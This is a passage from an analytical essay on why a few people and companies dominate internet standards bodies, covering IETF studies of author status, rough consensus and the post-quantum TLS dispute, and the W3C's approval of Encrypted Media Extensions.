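Olson's theory also suggests why a dominant company would keep entry open. Rivals in a market want fewer firms, because a sale that one makes is a sale the others lose. One company's use of a standard leaves no less of it for others, so those who pay for it usually welcome anyone who will share the cost or adopt the result. They may still fight over whose design goes into it, but they lose very little by admitting people who can't afford to do much of the work.

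The work companies choose to pay for fits this account well. Chipmakers write Linux code for their own hardware, and Bloomberg paid for CSS Grid because it wanted to use it. The account also predicts that rising costs will push smaller participants out. If the cost of the invented fix rose to 600,000 dollars, the large manufacturer would still pay, but a smaller one with 500,000 dollars to gain would drop out. The IETF now takes more than twice as long to publish a document as it did in 2001, which probably also pushes smaller participants out.

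Volunteers are harder to explain. Olson argued that people in large groups contribute when they get a reward that non-contributors don't. For example, a good record as a kernel developer can lead to a job. This is plausible, but if any private satisfaction counts as a reward, the theory can fit almost any behaviour.

Cost and stake are also a better explanation of who contributes than of who decides. A chipmaker such as Renesas has good reason to pay for Linux code, but doing so gives it little authority over code from other contributors.

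### Names and scarce attention

IETF working groups are more likely to adopt drafts by well-connected authors, but those authors may be well connected because they write good drafts. *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2014) explains why the effects of status and quality are hard to separate. A status effect exists only if people of different standing get different recognition for work of the same quality, and quality is very hard to measure.

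The IETF's office staff accidentally made it possible to measure how much a well-known name helps a draft. When someone submitted a draft, the staff emailed an announcement with the title, authors and summary to a public list. From 1999, they sometimes typed "et al." in place of some authors' names or left the names out altogether, mostly in the rush before the IETF's three yearly meetings. Simcoe and Waguespack (2011) used these missing names to measure the effect in *Status, Quality, and Attention*.

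An earlier version of the study, Simcoe and Waguespack (2009), in *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, gives the estimates in detail. They examined 3,719 drafts from 2000 to 2003 that individuals had submitted without a working group behind them. The staff had hidden at least one name in about a fifth of the announcements. Simcoe and Waguespack counted authors as high-status if they had ever chaired a working group, and the announcements of 127 drafts hid a chair's name. Their simplest model implies these publication rates:

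| Authors of the draft | All names visible | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| No working group chair | 5.5% | 0.4% |
| At least one chair | 15.6% | 3.9% |
| Advantage of having a chair | 10.1 points | 3.5 points |

Drafts with hidden names did worse whoever wrote them, probably because their authors had rushed them or because they arrived when everyone was busy. But the chairs' drafts lost 11.7 points, while the other drafts lost 5.1. The 6.6-point difference is the estimated effect of readers seeing a chair's name, or about two-thirds of the chairs' advantage. In the published paper, Simcoe and Waguespack put the share at up to three-quarters.

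This is much stronger evidence than a correlation between prominence and success. The staff's workload determined which names readers saw, so chairs whose names were omitted should have written drafts about as good as those of chairs whose names were shown. Comparing chairs with ordinary authors also removes the effect of the pre-meeting rush.

The staff usually kept the first author's name, so chairs whose names disappeared tended to be listed later and may have contributed less to the draft. This is a gap in the argument, but the result held when Simcoe and Waguespack excluded every draft with a chair as first author.

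A chair's draft came up on about 0.7 more mailing lists than an ordinary author's, but that lead shrank by about 0.5 lists if the announcement hid the chair's name. This is a large effect next to the average of 1.4 lists per draft, and a surprising one, because anyone could see all the names by opening the draft. The likely reason is that nobody could open every draft. The IETF received about 80 new or revised drafts a week, averaging 23 pages each, or more than 1,800 pages in total. Drafts with a hidden chair also went through fewer revisions. Comments help an author improve a draft, and an author who gets none may give up.

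Authors' names seemed to make no difference to the 1,326 drafts that working groups had already adopted. The groups published about 47 per cent of these, compared with 7 per cent of individual drafts. Simcoe and Waguespack think people read the adopted drafts carefully whoever wrote them, because the group had already decided the work mattered.

That finding is uncertain. The estimated effect was 0.1 points with a standard error of 8 points, so the data can't rule out a loss of 12 points, which would be two-thirds of the chairs' advantage in that group too. The firmest evidence about names concerns unsolicited drafts, which have less at stake because only working group drafts can become formal IETF standards. But most newcomers start with unsolicited drafts, and an unfamiliar name seems to hurt most there.

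### How small early leads grow

The sociologist Robert Merton called this sort of advantage the Matthew effect, after a Bible verse about giving more to those who already have plenty. A simple way to model it is preferential attachment, a rule under which the chance that a person gets the next tie is proportional to the number of ties they already have. If person *i* has $k_i$ ties, the chance is

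$$P_i = \frac{k_i}{\sum_j k_j}$$

Suppose two engineers, Ana and Ben, join a mailing list in the same week. Three people happen to reply to Ana's first message and one replies to Ben's. If each person's chance of getting the next reply is proportional to the replies they already have, Ana's chance is 3 in 4. Her expected share stays at three quarters, so by the time they have 100 replies between them, she can expect about 75 and Ben about 25. Her expected lead has grown from 2 to 50. If each later reply had been equally likely to go to either of them, her expected lead would still be 2.

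The early replies matter most. The fifth reply moves Ana's chance of getting the next one from 75 per cent to either 80 or 60, but the 101st moves it by less than one point. A third person who joins then with one reply will find it very hard to catch up, because they have less than a 1 in 100 chance of getting the next one.

Skill plays no part in this. If Ana and Ben had started with one reply each, there would be about an even chance that one of them would have at least 75 of the first 100 replies. An outsider who saw the totals would probably conclude that the leader was a much better engineer.

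The IETF data support one step in this process, since publishing one document seems to help an author get attention for the next. When Simcoe and Waguespack included both chair status and the number of RFCs the authors had already published, the effect of hiding a name depended on past RFCs, and chair status added almost nothing.

The advantage appears to shrink as it accumulates. In one of Simcoe and Waguespack's models, a first RFC is associated with a chance of publication about 3.5 percentage points higher, and about 2.3 of those points depend on readers seeing the name. Going from ten RFCs to eleven adds only about 0.4 points. The model's logarithmic scale for past RFCs builds in some of this decline. But if the decline is roughly right, the process would tend to produce a group of well-known people rather than one person who gets everything.

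Real bodies also depart from the model because people retire, companies lose interest and new companies arrive with money. Pure preferential attachment would have kept Nokia ahead of Huawei at the IETF and Novell near the top in Linux. The model is better at explaining why individual newcomers need years to become central than at predicting which companies will lead.

### Does growth itself concentrate authority?

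In the early twentieth century, the sociologist Robert Michels wanted to know why political parties that started out democratic became less so as they grew. *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (Shaw and Hill, 2014) summarises his "iron law of oligarchy" in two parts. As an organisation grows larger and more complex, a small group of leaders gains a monopoly over the means of control. Those leaders then develop interests of their own and steer the organisation towards those interests.

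Shaw and Hill tested the law on wikis, websites that their readers can edit. They used the complete records, up to April 2010, of wikis hosted by Wikia, a company that let people set up wikis on subjects such as games, television and cities. Most of the 76,473 wikis were tiny, so they took the largest 1 per cent and removed those with corrupted data. This left 683 wikis and 146,858 weekly observations.

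Some users of a wiki are administrators, who can delete pages and block other people. A wiki can have any number of administrators at no cost, so nothing technical forces it to have a small elite. Shaw and Hill found that the odds of appointing a new administrator in a given week were about 14 per cent lower for each doubling of registered contributors (an odds ratio of 0.81 for a one-unit rise in the natural logarithm of contributors). The Seattle Wiki, for instance, kept gaining contributors until 2010 but had not added an administrator since late 2005.

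The 0.81 figure is easy to misread because it holds a wiki's current activity constant, and busier wikis were more likely to appoint an administrator. Based on Shaw and Hill's published coefficients, a wiki that doubled its contributors, pages, weekly editors and weekly edits, while keeping the same administrators, would have about 10 per cent higher odds of appointing a new one. Growing wikis therefore keep appointing administrators, but barely faster than before, so administrators become scarcer relative to everyone else.

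In larger wikis, administrators also did more of the editing on pages about rules and policy, after allowing for the total amount of such editing, while other users did not. Administrators in these wikis reversed more edits by experienced contributors too. Shaw and Hill treat these reversals as a sign that leaders and members wanted different things. To leave out most vandalism, they counted only reversals of edits by people with a record of accepted edits. But an administrator may also reverse an experienced person's edit because it was wrong. The changes were small, at fractions of an edit per week in a typical wiki.

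The evidence is therefore better for the first part of Michels's law than for the second. Some of the wikis were also more democratic than the rest, so the law describes a tendency. It is uncertain how far the law applies to software. *Deconstructing written rules and hierarchy in peer produced software communities* (2022) treats it as an open question whether open-source projects develop conventional power structures.

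Michels wrote about parties with offices and officials, but Jo Freeman's *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* (1972) describes elites in groups that tried to do without either. Freeman drew on experience of the American women's liberation movement, where many groups avoided formal leaders on principle. She argued that every group has a structure. If it has no official one, friends who talk outside meetings end up running the group without conspiring to do so. Outsiders can't challenge their power because the group doesn't officially recognize it.

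Freeman's remedy was to make the rules for decisions explicit and available to everyone. In a passage reprinted in *Collaborative Futures*, a FLOSS Manuals book about open collaboration, she expected this to hinder informal control but not abolish it. Her essay relies on her observations rather than counts, so it can't show how common the problem is. Applied to the bodies with the fewest formal positions, it predicts that newcomers will struggle to find out who decides.

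### Is the core simply better?

Some participants write better protocols than others, and some spend far more time on the work. If the core consists of the most able and hardest-working participants, concentration may mean the standards body is working well, and it makes sense for readers to look first at drafts by people they know.

Simcoe and Waguespack tested whether IETF readers were too lenient with drafts by chairs. If they were, weak drafts would have got through, and other people would probably have cited the chairs' published documents less often than other authors' documents. They compared citations to 479 RFCs that had begun as individual drafts. Later RFCs cited the chairs' documents more often, US patents cited both groups about equally, and the results for academic articles were inconclusive. They tentatively concluded that a familiar name was a reasonable guide to quality.

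Average citations are a weak test of whether chairs' drafts face a more lenient standard. Leniency would show up in the drafts that barely passed, and a few outstanding documents by chairs could raise the average enough to hide it. Citations from later RFCs may also reflect the same deference to well-known names.

The working group drafts give the skill explanation some support. Drafts with a chair as an author were about 18 percentage points more likely to become RFCs, with no sign that seeing the chair's name caused the difference. Most of that gap disappeared when Simcoe and Waguespack controlled for past RFCs, so it seems to reflect a record of getting documents through, which depends on knowledge of the process as well as skill.

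Skill alone can't explain the results for individual drafts. If only quality mattered, hiding a chair's name would have hurt a draft no more than hiding anyone else's. *Seeing Stars*, a study of Major League Baseball umpires, found a similar effect in a setting where quality is easier to measure. Umpires gave high-status pitchers the benefit of the doubt on pitches whose true position the researchers could check. The umpires' errors also led to real differences in how the pitchers and their teams performed.

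Early attention probably builds skill in standards bodies, which makes it hard to separate skill from the other explanations for a small core. People who get comments early learn what reviewers want and why earlier designs failed. Ten years later they may well be the best people for the job, partly because they got attention when someone equally promising didn't. Effort is also hard to separate from the other explanations, since the time people can put in depends partly on who pays for it.

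So the core's members are probably better, on average, than the people outside it. That doesn't show that they started out better, or that the people who gave up early would have done worse with the same help. Testing this would require giving early reviews to randomly chosen newcomers and following them for years. The accident at the IETF is the closest thing to that experiment, but it only changed what people read in an announcement.

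### Which explanation fits which body?

The best-supported explanation for the IETF's small core is that people pay more attention to familiar names. Some emails announcing new drafts left out authors' names, which made it possible to measure the effect of those names. The cost of taking part and companies' stake in the outcome better explain why a few companies employ so many of the authors.

The cost and stake explanations also fit the W3C, where browser makers have the most to gain or lose and the membership fee discourages organisations with less at stake. But the browser makers' power over the outcome comes mainly from the implementer veto, which none of the four explanations covers.

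Different explanations fit writing Linux patches and accepting them. Companies pay for the code they need, while maintainers build up trust over years of accepting good patches, much as Ana built up replies. Michels's law fits Linux poorly, since accepting patches is less concentrated among individuals than it was in 2009.

Python seemed to fit Michels's iron law of oligarchy when most of the people elected to its first council were already prominent. Later elections have replaced nearly all of them, but the same group of core developers still does the voting.

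Ethereum is the closest to what Freeman described, because being a core developer there is only a matter of reputation. The Ethereum Foundation also acts as Olson's large member, since it pays for work that benefits everyone who uses the network. The people it pays have more time than anyone else to work out what should change next.

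## Whom does deciding by consensus favour?

A draft with a familiar name on it is more likely to get attention at the IETF, but the working group still has to agree to publish it. The IETF decides by rough consensus instead of voting, partly so that a company can't win by sending more people. This protects someone who has found a real flaw in a proposal. It works less well when people disagree about whose design to use or how much risk to accept, because the advantage then often goes to whoever has the resources to keep arguing.

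### Weighing objections instead of counting them

*Working Group Guidelines* (Bradner, 1998) states that people take part in working groups as individuals, not as representatives of their employers. The dominant view should generally prevail, but "volume or persistence" doesn't make a view dominant. The chair decides whether the group has reached rough consensus, for which 51 per cent support isn't enough and 99 per cent is more than enough.

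*On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains how a chair should judge rough consensus. Participants kept asking why they couldn't just vote, and the same disputes kept coming back. Resnick tells chairs to look at the reasons people give. The group has to address every objection, but it doesn't have to do what the objector wants. Once the group has understood the objection and has good reasons to go ahead anyway, the chair can declare rough consensus even if the objector still disagrees. In meetings, chairs often ask people to hum for the option they prefer, which gives a rough idea of support without a count.

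On this view, a proposal might lack rough consensus with a hundred people for it and five against, or have it with five for and a hundred against. Suppose a company sends 40 engineers to support its draft, and one student points out that the protocol would leak users' passwords. The chair can't declare consensus until the group has dealt with the leak. If the 40 engineers instead oppose a rival's draft but can't say what is wrong with it, the chair can declare consensus despite their opposition.

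A 2013 review of *draft-resnick-on-consensus-05*, an early version of Resnick's text, objected that the text changed IETF practice while claiming only to clarify it. Bradner's rules refer to a dominant view and to percentages, so they give some weight to how many people agree. Resnick's text also has less formal force than Bradner's rules, because the IETF published it for information only.

Anyone who thinks a chair has judged wrongly can appeal to the Area Director, then to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which consists mainly of Area Directors, and then to the Internet Architecture Board (IAB). According to btw.media's *RFC 2026 and the rights of an objector*, they have two months to appeal and are entitled to serious consideration, but not to the remedy they ask for. The people who hear the appeal also tend to work closely with those who made the decision.

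### How a few people can still steer the result

Rough consensus takes power away from the largest group, but it gives much of that power to the chair. Area Directors choose the chairs, usually from people who are already prominent.

The chair also chooses which question to ask. A group that would never agree that the internet needs a particular protocol may agree that a draft of it is a reasonable place to start. Once the group adopts the draft, discussion moves on to what the text should say, and anyone who still thinks the protocol is a bad idea can seem to be reopening a settled question.

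The editor then turns the discussion into text, making many small choices that the group has not discussed. Each choice stands unless someone notices it, objects and persuades the others. This favours people whose employers pay them to follow every round of comments.

### Why it can pay to hold out

Large companies also use consensus against each other. Simcoe (2008), in *Standard Setting Committees*, modelled a committee in which each member has its own design and everyone must accept the same one. In each round the members pay a cost to take part, they may improve their designs, and the member with the best design makes an offer. If anyone refuses, the committee tries again. A member whose design has lost accepts the offer if

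$$\pi(x,0) + \gamma b \ge \beta V$$

Here $\pi(x,0)$ is the value of the winning design, of quality *x*, to a member who didn't propose it. The winner may add a concession that costs it *b*, such as a cheap patent licence, and the other side receives a fraction $\gamma$ of *b*. *V* is what the member expects to gain from another round, and $\beta$ discounts it because the gain comes later.

Suppose two companies each gain 10 million dollars from having a standard, and the one whose design wins gains 6 million more. The company that is behind gets 10 million if it accepts its rival's design now. If it waits another round, it has an even chance of getting 16 million or 10 million, which averages 13 million. The round costs each company 1 million, and the delay reduces what is left by a tenth, so waiting is worth 10.8 million. The company therefore refuses, even though the two companies together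 would get 26 million now and only 21.6 million after the delay. If winning brought no extra profit, waiting would be worth only 8.1 million and the company would accept.

The company that is ahead could end the delay by offering its rival a concession worth 0.8 million dollars. But if only a tenth of what it gives up reaches the rival, the concession would cost it 8 million, and it would do better to wait too. Simcoe's main theoretical result is that committees wait longer than is good for their members as a whole when winning brings private profit and concessions are inefficient. Some delay is still useful, because designs can improve between rounds.

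In Simcoe's model, all members pay the same cost to take part, but real participants' costs differ. If another round cost the company that is behind 3 million dollars instead of 1 million, waiting would be worth only 9 million, and it would accept its rival's design. Simcoe likewise expects a committee to settle quickly when one member has far more resources or better technology. Quick agreement can therefore mean that one company is dominant, while a long fight can mean that the companies are evenly matched.

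Simcoe tested the model on 2,601 drafts that IETF working groups received between 1993 and 2003 and that were revised at least once. He measured commercial stakes by the share of email domains on a group's mailing list that ended in .com or .net, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Across the IETF, this ratio rose from 55 per cent in 1993 to 80 per cent by late 2001.

Commercial groups might be slow for other reasons, such as working on harder problems. Simcoe therefore compared standards with documents that the IETF publishes without endorsing, which go through the same process, often in the same groups, but matter less commercially. Standards took 774 days on average and the other documents 595. Each additional percentage point in a group's commercial share was associated with standards taking about 8 days longer relative to the other documents, or about 200 days for a 25-point rise.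 The estimate changed little when Simcoe compared documents within the same group or accounted for how authors choose between the two kinds.

The effect was larger in areas where IETF protocols meet companies' own products, such as routers, which fits the idea that companies were protecting their designs. But companies that plan to implement a standard also have reason to check it carefully, which would slow standards more than other documents even if nobody were holding out. The study measures how long agreement took, so it can't show who got their way.

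### Standardising what already exists

A company can avoid some of this bargaining by building its protocol first. Google designed QUIC, which carries web traffic over encrypted connections, and was using it between its Chrome browser and its own servers years before the IETF formed a working group for it in 2016. The IETF published the standard in 2021. Google had earlier done much the same with SPDY, which became the basis for HTTP/2. In *Collaboration in the IETF* (2021), Michael Welzl and colleagues asked whether large companies were using the IETF to approve protocols already established in practice.

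The usual reply is that the IETF has always valued "running code", and that a protocol tested on real traffic is a better starting point than one that exists only on paper. The working group also changed QUIC a great deal, replacing Google's method of setting up encryption with TLS 1.3, an existing IETF standard, and making the protocol usable for more than web pages.

Google's early deployment did much to ensure that the IETF would standardise a protocol of this kind, though it didn't let Google dictate the details. Because Google ran both the browser and the servers, it could also have kept using its own version if it disliked the result, an option that a group without products doesn't have.

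### The dispute over post-quantum encryption

Participants also cited deployment as an argument in the IETF's most bitter recent dispute, which concerns TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web connections. At the start of a connection, a browser and a server agree on a secret key. A large quantum computer would break older methods of agreeing on a key, such as elliptic-curve cryptography, and an attacker can record traffic now and decrypt it later. ML-KEM, which the US standards agency NIST adopted in 2024, is meant to resist such attacks.

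Most of the TLS working group wants to combine the two methods, so that a connection stays secret as long as either one is unbroken. Browsers already offer this hybrid, and about 70 per cent of browser traffic to the network company Cloudflare uses it, according to Kernel-Error's *Post-Quantum-TLS wird ernst* (2026). The IETF has published it as RFC 10024 and recommends the most widely used combination. The dispute is over a separate draft on using ML-KEM alone.

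The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein leads the opposition. On his blog, cr.yp.to (2025), he argues that the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its British partner, GCHQ, want standards bodies to weaken encryption by dropping the older layer, and that the NSA can get its way by spending money. He compares the standalone version to a car sold without seatbelts. Other opponents make the case without accusing the NSA. The cryptographer Tibor Jager wrote that relying only on ML-KEM was unwise because almost every broken system once seemed safe, and the second layer adds very little overhead.

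Supporters of the draft point out that nobody has found a flaw in ML-KEM, which came out of a public international competition. Some governments want or require the standalone version, and companies that sell to them have to follow their rules. The draft would be an Informational document that the IETF doesn't recommend using. In *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* (2026), a cryptography mailing list thread, supporter Viktor Dukhovni argued that the draft would only give people who choose standalone ML-KEM a stable description of how to use it.

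The working group's chairs asked in April 2025 whether to adopt the draft and declared consensus two weeks later. One of the three chairs, Deirdre Connolly, wrote the draft and took no part in the decision. Bernstein complained the day the chairs declared consensus, and in June he submitted *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* to the Area Directors.

Paul Wouters, the Area Director responsible for the group, refused to process the complaint, mainly because Bernstein had included a statement that seemed to reject the IETF's rules on reusing contributions. In its October response, the IESG (2025) rejected Bernstein's appeal and told him to refile the complaint in a valid form. It agreed with him that his filtered email account was no reason to refuse the complaint. After another appeal, the IESG (2025) asked Wouters to judge whether the group had reached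 rough consensus.

Bernstein had waited 200 days for a formal ruling on that question, though his own wording caused part of the delay. The person who issued the ruling had already answered the substance of his complaint the day after he made it.

Wouters (2025) counted 23 people in favour of adoption, 6 against and 1 undecided. Bernstein counted 20 in favour, 2 conditionally in favour and 7 against. Opponents made up between a fifth and a quarter of both counts, so the disagreement was mostly about how much weight their objections deserved. Wouters found that the objections rested on personal opinions about risk and trust that others didn't share. He added that the standalone version was already in use and had its own code points, the registry numbers that browsers and servers use to identify a method. An RFC would at least let the IETF publish warnings.

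### Three last calls

A working group normally makes a last call, a final request for comments, before it sends a document to the IESG. After the first last call, in late 2025, the chairs said there was no consensus to publish the draft as it stood. They asked the author to address the objections and made a second last call in February 2026.

On his blog, cr.yp.to (2026), Bernstein went through the replies by name and counted 22 people against publication and 21 in favour. By his count, opposition had tripled since adoption, while support had barely changed. He judged that about 20 of the 22 had objections that small edits couldn't fix. The chairs took nearly a month to respond, gave no count and listed three issues for the author to work on. Bernstein compared them to referees who hide the scoreboard and order a rematch. He is a party to the dispute, but he published the names and quotations,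 so others can check his count.

Several supporters argued that earlier steps had already settled the matter. One said the code points already existed, so the group only had to decide whether to document them. Nico Williams (2026) had opposed adoption but wrote that publication couldn't now be "held up by a desire for a different outcome to the adoption call".

The IETF's *WG Last Call* (2026) message opened a third round on 24 June. This time the chairs asked directly whether the group should publish a document on standalone ML-KEM, and said they would stop discussing the draft if there was no consensus. Both sides brought in new people. On his campaign page, Bernstein asked readers to join the mailing list and object, and complained that an NSA employee who had never posted there before had written in support. According to an opponent in the same cryptography thread, the chairs also made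 Bernstein's messages wait up to two business days for approval during the two-week discussion, because of a copyright note he attached to them.

On 19 July one of the chairs, Joseph Salowey, declared rough consensus to publish. *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that more people supported the draft than opposed it, but that Salowey didn't rely on the raw count. Among people who were already participants or had shown expertise, the chairs put support at "roughly 7/10". An official at the European Commission asked for the numbers and the method. Salowey replied that the emails were public, that rough consensus had no fixed threshold, and that the chairs would not release any further analysis.

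The chairs had good reason to discount a crowd of recruits. One defender of the process wrote in the cryptography thread that thousands of people drive trucks across a bridge, but nobody asks them how to design it. That argument is close to Resnick's advice. But discounting recruits meant that although anyone could join the discussion, the chairs decided whose support counted, and being an existing participant was one way to qualify. Ivezic, who runs a consulting firm for quantum security, thinks the group's answer was defensible but that the chairs should have explained how they reached it.

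The IAB rejected Bernstein's latest appeal on 30 June. The IESG asked the whole IETF for comments on the draft until 13 August and planned to decide within weeks. By then, the dispute had lasted 16 months.

### Which objections succeed

The opponents didn't stop the draft, but some of them got it changed. Jacob Appelbaum pointed out that the method shows the other party raw output from a computer's random-number generator, and the author added a warning. Muhammad Usama Sardar, who had objected in earlier rounds, wrote that the revised draft resolved his technical concerns. Objections like these can succeed even if only one person makes them, because others can check the problem and see whether new text fixes it.

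Jager's worry that someone may one day break ML-KEM is different. It could turn out to be right, but no wording can remove the risk and nobody can measure it now. If the group understands the objection and goes ahead anyway, outsiders can hardly tell whether it weighed the risk carefully or the objectors were just outnumbered. The chair's judgement matters most in these cases, so this is also when the chair most needs to explain it.

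Stamina also matters in consensus calls. A call that ends without consensus doesn't necessarily end a draft's chances, because the chairs can ask for changes and call again, as they did twice with this one. In the third call, they said for the first time that they would drop the draft if there was no consensus. A draft with a 30 per cent chance of passing each of three independent calls would have about a 66 per cent chance of passing at least one. Real calls aren't independent, because the text and the participants change. But opponents have to turn up every time, and as Bernstein wrote in another post on cr.yp.to (2026), the majority that forms is a majority of "those who can afford to keep showing up".

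Objectors can use stamina too. Filippo Valsorda said he supported publication partly "to end the DoS on the resources of this WG", comparing the argument to a denial-of-service attack, which floods a computer with requests. According to the chairs, the largest group in the first last call wanted to publish the draft as it stood, so a simple vote might have passed it in December 2025. Under rough consensus, it did not pass until July 2026.

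Consensus therefore protects a small participant most when it has found a problem that others can verify. It offers much less protection to one that only wants a different design, because the group can hear the request, answer it and proceed. Large companies can use the same rules to delay each other for months, as they may have done in Simcoe's data, but a volunteer with the same complaint would probably have to give up sooner.

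## Is concentration the same as corporate capture?

Bernstein's claim that the NSA can get its way at the IETF by spending money is an accusation of capture. Advertising companies have made a similar accusation about Google at the W3C. A participant's share of the work is not enough to show whether either accusation is true.

### A test for capture

A decision amounts to capture if it meets all three of these conditions: it goes the way a dominant participant wanted, it works against the body's purpose, and it happens because of the participant's position rather than its argument. Position means anything that would give the participant influence whatever it argued, such as a large staff, a patent, the job of chair or a product that everyone else has to work with. It isn't capture when a company wins because it has the best design.

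Employment is weak evidence of capture, because an engineer who supports their employer's proposal may be following orders or may think the proposal is good. They may even have helped persuade the employer to support it.

Winning is weak evidence too. Suppose a company that relies on good arguments wins 70 per cent of its disputes, and a company that has captured the body wins 90 per cent. Someone who starts out thinking the two explanations equally likely, and then sees the company win once, should raise the chance of capture only from 50 to 56 per cent:

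$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.7} \approx 0.56$$

If the company loses, the chance should fall to 25 per cent, which is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3). Ten wins in a row would raise it to about 92 per cent if the disputes were independent. A list of a company's wins is therefore weak evidence unless it also includes the losses.

| Evidence | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Many participants have the same employer | Little, since they may agree on the merits |
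| The dominant company wins one dispute | Little |
| An argument fails when an outsider makes it and succeeds when the dominant company does | Capture, because only the speaker changed |
| The body breaks its own rules or drops a stated aim to reach the result | Capture, if the dominant company gains |
| Officials refuse to consider objections that would hurt the dominant company | Capture, unless they had a neutral reason |
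| The dominant company loses a decision it cared about | Against capture |
| Rivals with opposing interests support the decision | Against capture by one company |

The IETF announcements with missing names come closest to a test in which only the speaker changes, but the comparison was between working group chairs and other authors, not between large and small companies.

The trade publication BTW Media suggests looking for control in four places: the text of the standard, the patents, the code that different products share, and the default settings of widely used products. It is most concerned when one company is strong in all four. The list helps identify where a company's influence comes from, but it isn't a test of capture, because a company could become strong in all four by building something good that nobody else had bothered to build.

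### Copy-protected video at the W3C

Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) is a W3C standard for playing copy-protected video in a browser. Film studios usually require services such as Netflix to use digital rights management (DRM), software that restricts how people can copy and play what they have paid for. The services used to rely on plug-ins such as Adobe Flash and Microsoft Silverlight, but these had frequent security flaws and browser makers were dropping them. The HTML video feature that replaced them couldn't play encrypted films.

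Under EME, a web page checks which decryption modules the browser has, chooses one and exchanges messages with it. The module then unlocks the video. The standard covers the messages but leaves the module to outside companies. It defines one simple scheme, ClearKey, but the studios want stronger protection. A browser that plays Netflix films therefore needs a module whose code its users can't inspect.

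Mason's doctoral thesis *‘Lowering your standards’?* (2019) traces the dispute from early 2012, when employees of Microsoft, Google and Netflix submitted the proposal for Encrypted Media Extensions (EME). Critics said that open-source browsers couldn't include closed modules, that hidden code was a security risk, and that DRM blocks lawful uses such as saving a video to watch offline. Supporters replied that without EME the studios would move their films into separate apps, where nobody would review the software for accessibility. Ian Hickson, who worked for Google and edited the WHATWG's HTML standard, called the proposal "unethical", so a count by employer would have listed one of its fiercest critics as a supporter.

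The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that belonged to the W3C, focused on the law. The United States and many other countries prohibit breaking DRM even for otherwise lawful reasons, so a researcher who looks for flaws in a DRM module risks a lawsuit. The EFF wanted W3C members to promise not to sue such researchers. The Ethereum Foundation, also a W3C member, filed its own formal objection. In *Statement Objecting To EME as a W3C Recommendation*, Pitts (2017) pointed out that many of the foundation's developers do security research.

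Accounts of what happened to the proposed promise differ. The W3C said that an "overwhelming majority" of participants rejected it. The EFF (2017) complained that the W3C had never put the question to its members. According to Mason, the proposal did go to the Advisory Committee but didn't gain enough support to become a condition of the standard. The W3C instead began work on voluntary guidelines for companies, which the EFF considered inadequate.

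Tim Berners-Lee, the W3C's Director, made the final decision despite misgivings about DRM. He argued that the web should have room for paid films as well as free material, and that refusing would change nothing because the W3C couldn't forbid DRM. When he approved EME on 6 July 2017, he cited security, privacy and accessibility, and wrote that it "remains a better alternative for users than other platforms" (InfoQ, 2017).

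The EFF appealed with the support of at least 5 per cent of the members, which forced what Mason describes as the first official vote on a specification in the W3C's history. According to the W3C, 108 members supported the decision, 57 opposed it and 20 abstained. The W3C published the standard in September and the EFF resigned. Techdirt's *EFF Resigns From W3C After DRM In HTML Is Approved In Secret Vote* (2017) argued that once the film industry and Netflix insisted on DRM, the W3C made clear that there was no real debate to have.

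The result clearly suited Google, Microsoft and Netflix. Whether it went against the W3C's purpose depends on which purpose one means. Closed modules make it harder to build a fully open browser, but EME kept films on the web and replaced some troublesome plug-ins.

Each member organisation had one vote, so headcount didn't decide the result. But businesses made up 292 of the W3C's 423 members (69 per cent) at the end of 2016. The W3C didn't publish how each member voted, so outsiders can't check whether members voted with their commercial interests.

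Market position mattered more outside the W3C than inside it. Mozilla opposed DRM in principle, but Chrome and Safari had already added EME, and in May 2014 Mozilla announced that Firefox would support it too, because people would otherwise have to switch browsers to watch films. The W3C approved the standard three years later. Streaming Media's *W3C Announces Publication of EME as a "Recommendation or Web Standard"* expected the approval to change little commercially because the market had already moved. Berners-Lee was probably right that a refusal wouldn't have stopped DRM, but it would have denied DRM the W3C's endorsement, which was what many opponents wanted.

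### Objections that never got an answer

How the W3C handled the argument is better evidence for capture. Mason coded 867 messages from 66 discussions on the W3C's mailing lists for whether people were working towards a shared solution and whether they gave reasons or evidence for their views.

| Subject | Constructive (%) | Gave reasons or evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | 75 | 48 |
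| Security | 63 | 46 |
| Interoperability | 38 | 40 |
| Preventing copying | 15 | 33 |
| Users' rights | 13 | 47 |

People discussing users' rights gave reasons about as often as people discussing accessibility, but their discussions were far less likely to make progress, so poor arguments probably don't explain the difference. Messages about the need to prevent copying contained the least supporting argument. Mason thinks this is partly because the studios' representatives seldom took part and other people cited the studios' requirements without explaining them.

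The chairs had ruled early in 2013 that EME was within the working group's scope and that people should raise only technical problems with the draft. They sent those who objected to DRM itself to a separate community group, which had no formal influence over the standard. Critics could therefore help improve EME but could hardly argue in the working group that the W3C shouldn't publish it. Mason calls this "internal exclusion", meaning that people may speak but others ignore or dismiss what they say.

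The chairs did have a neutral reason. Engineers on a mailing list can't settle copyright law, and Berners-Lee had backed the ruling on scope. He also publicly answered the objections of principle. The ruling helped everyone who wanted DRM, so it looks more like an industry's shared outlook than capture by Google. But it meant that the studios' requirement got much less scrutiny than the software that met it.

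Mason also found the W3C more open than its critics often suggest. The working group's discussions and documents were public, and every major outside criticism reached the mailing lists. The people posting there were much less varied. Of the 80 who posted at least five messages, 4 were women and none were from Africa. Mason concludes that the W3C's process isn't legitimate enough for standards that also settle questions of public policy. The analysis covers a single dispute, which the W3C's chief executive called one of the most divisive in its history, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to ordinary working groups.

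### The dispute over advertising in Chrome

In the advertising dispute, Google's interests clashed directly with its competitors'. A third-party cookie is a small piece of data that the browser stores for a site other than the one the user is visiting. Advertising companies use these cookies to recognise the same person on different sites. In 2019 Google proposed the Privacy Sandbox, a plan to limit this tracking, and later said it would replace third-party cookies in Chrome with tools built into the browser. One of these tools, Protected Audience, ran advertising auctions on the user's device.

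Google makes Chrome and sells advertising. Its competitors feared that they would lose the ability to track users while Google kept it. Google discussed its proposals at the W3C, so the competitors complained about the W3C too.

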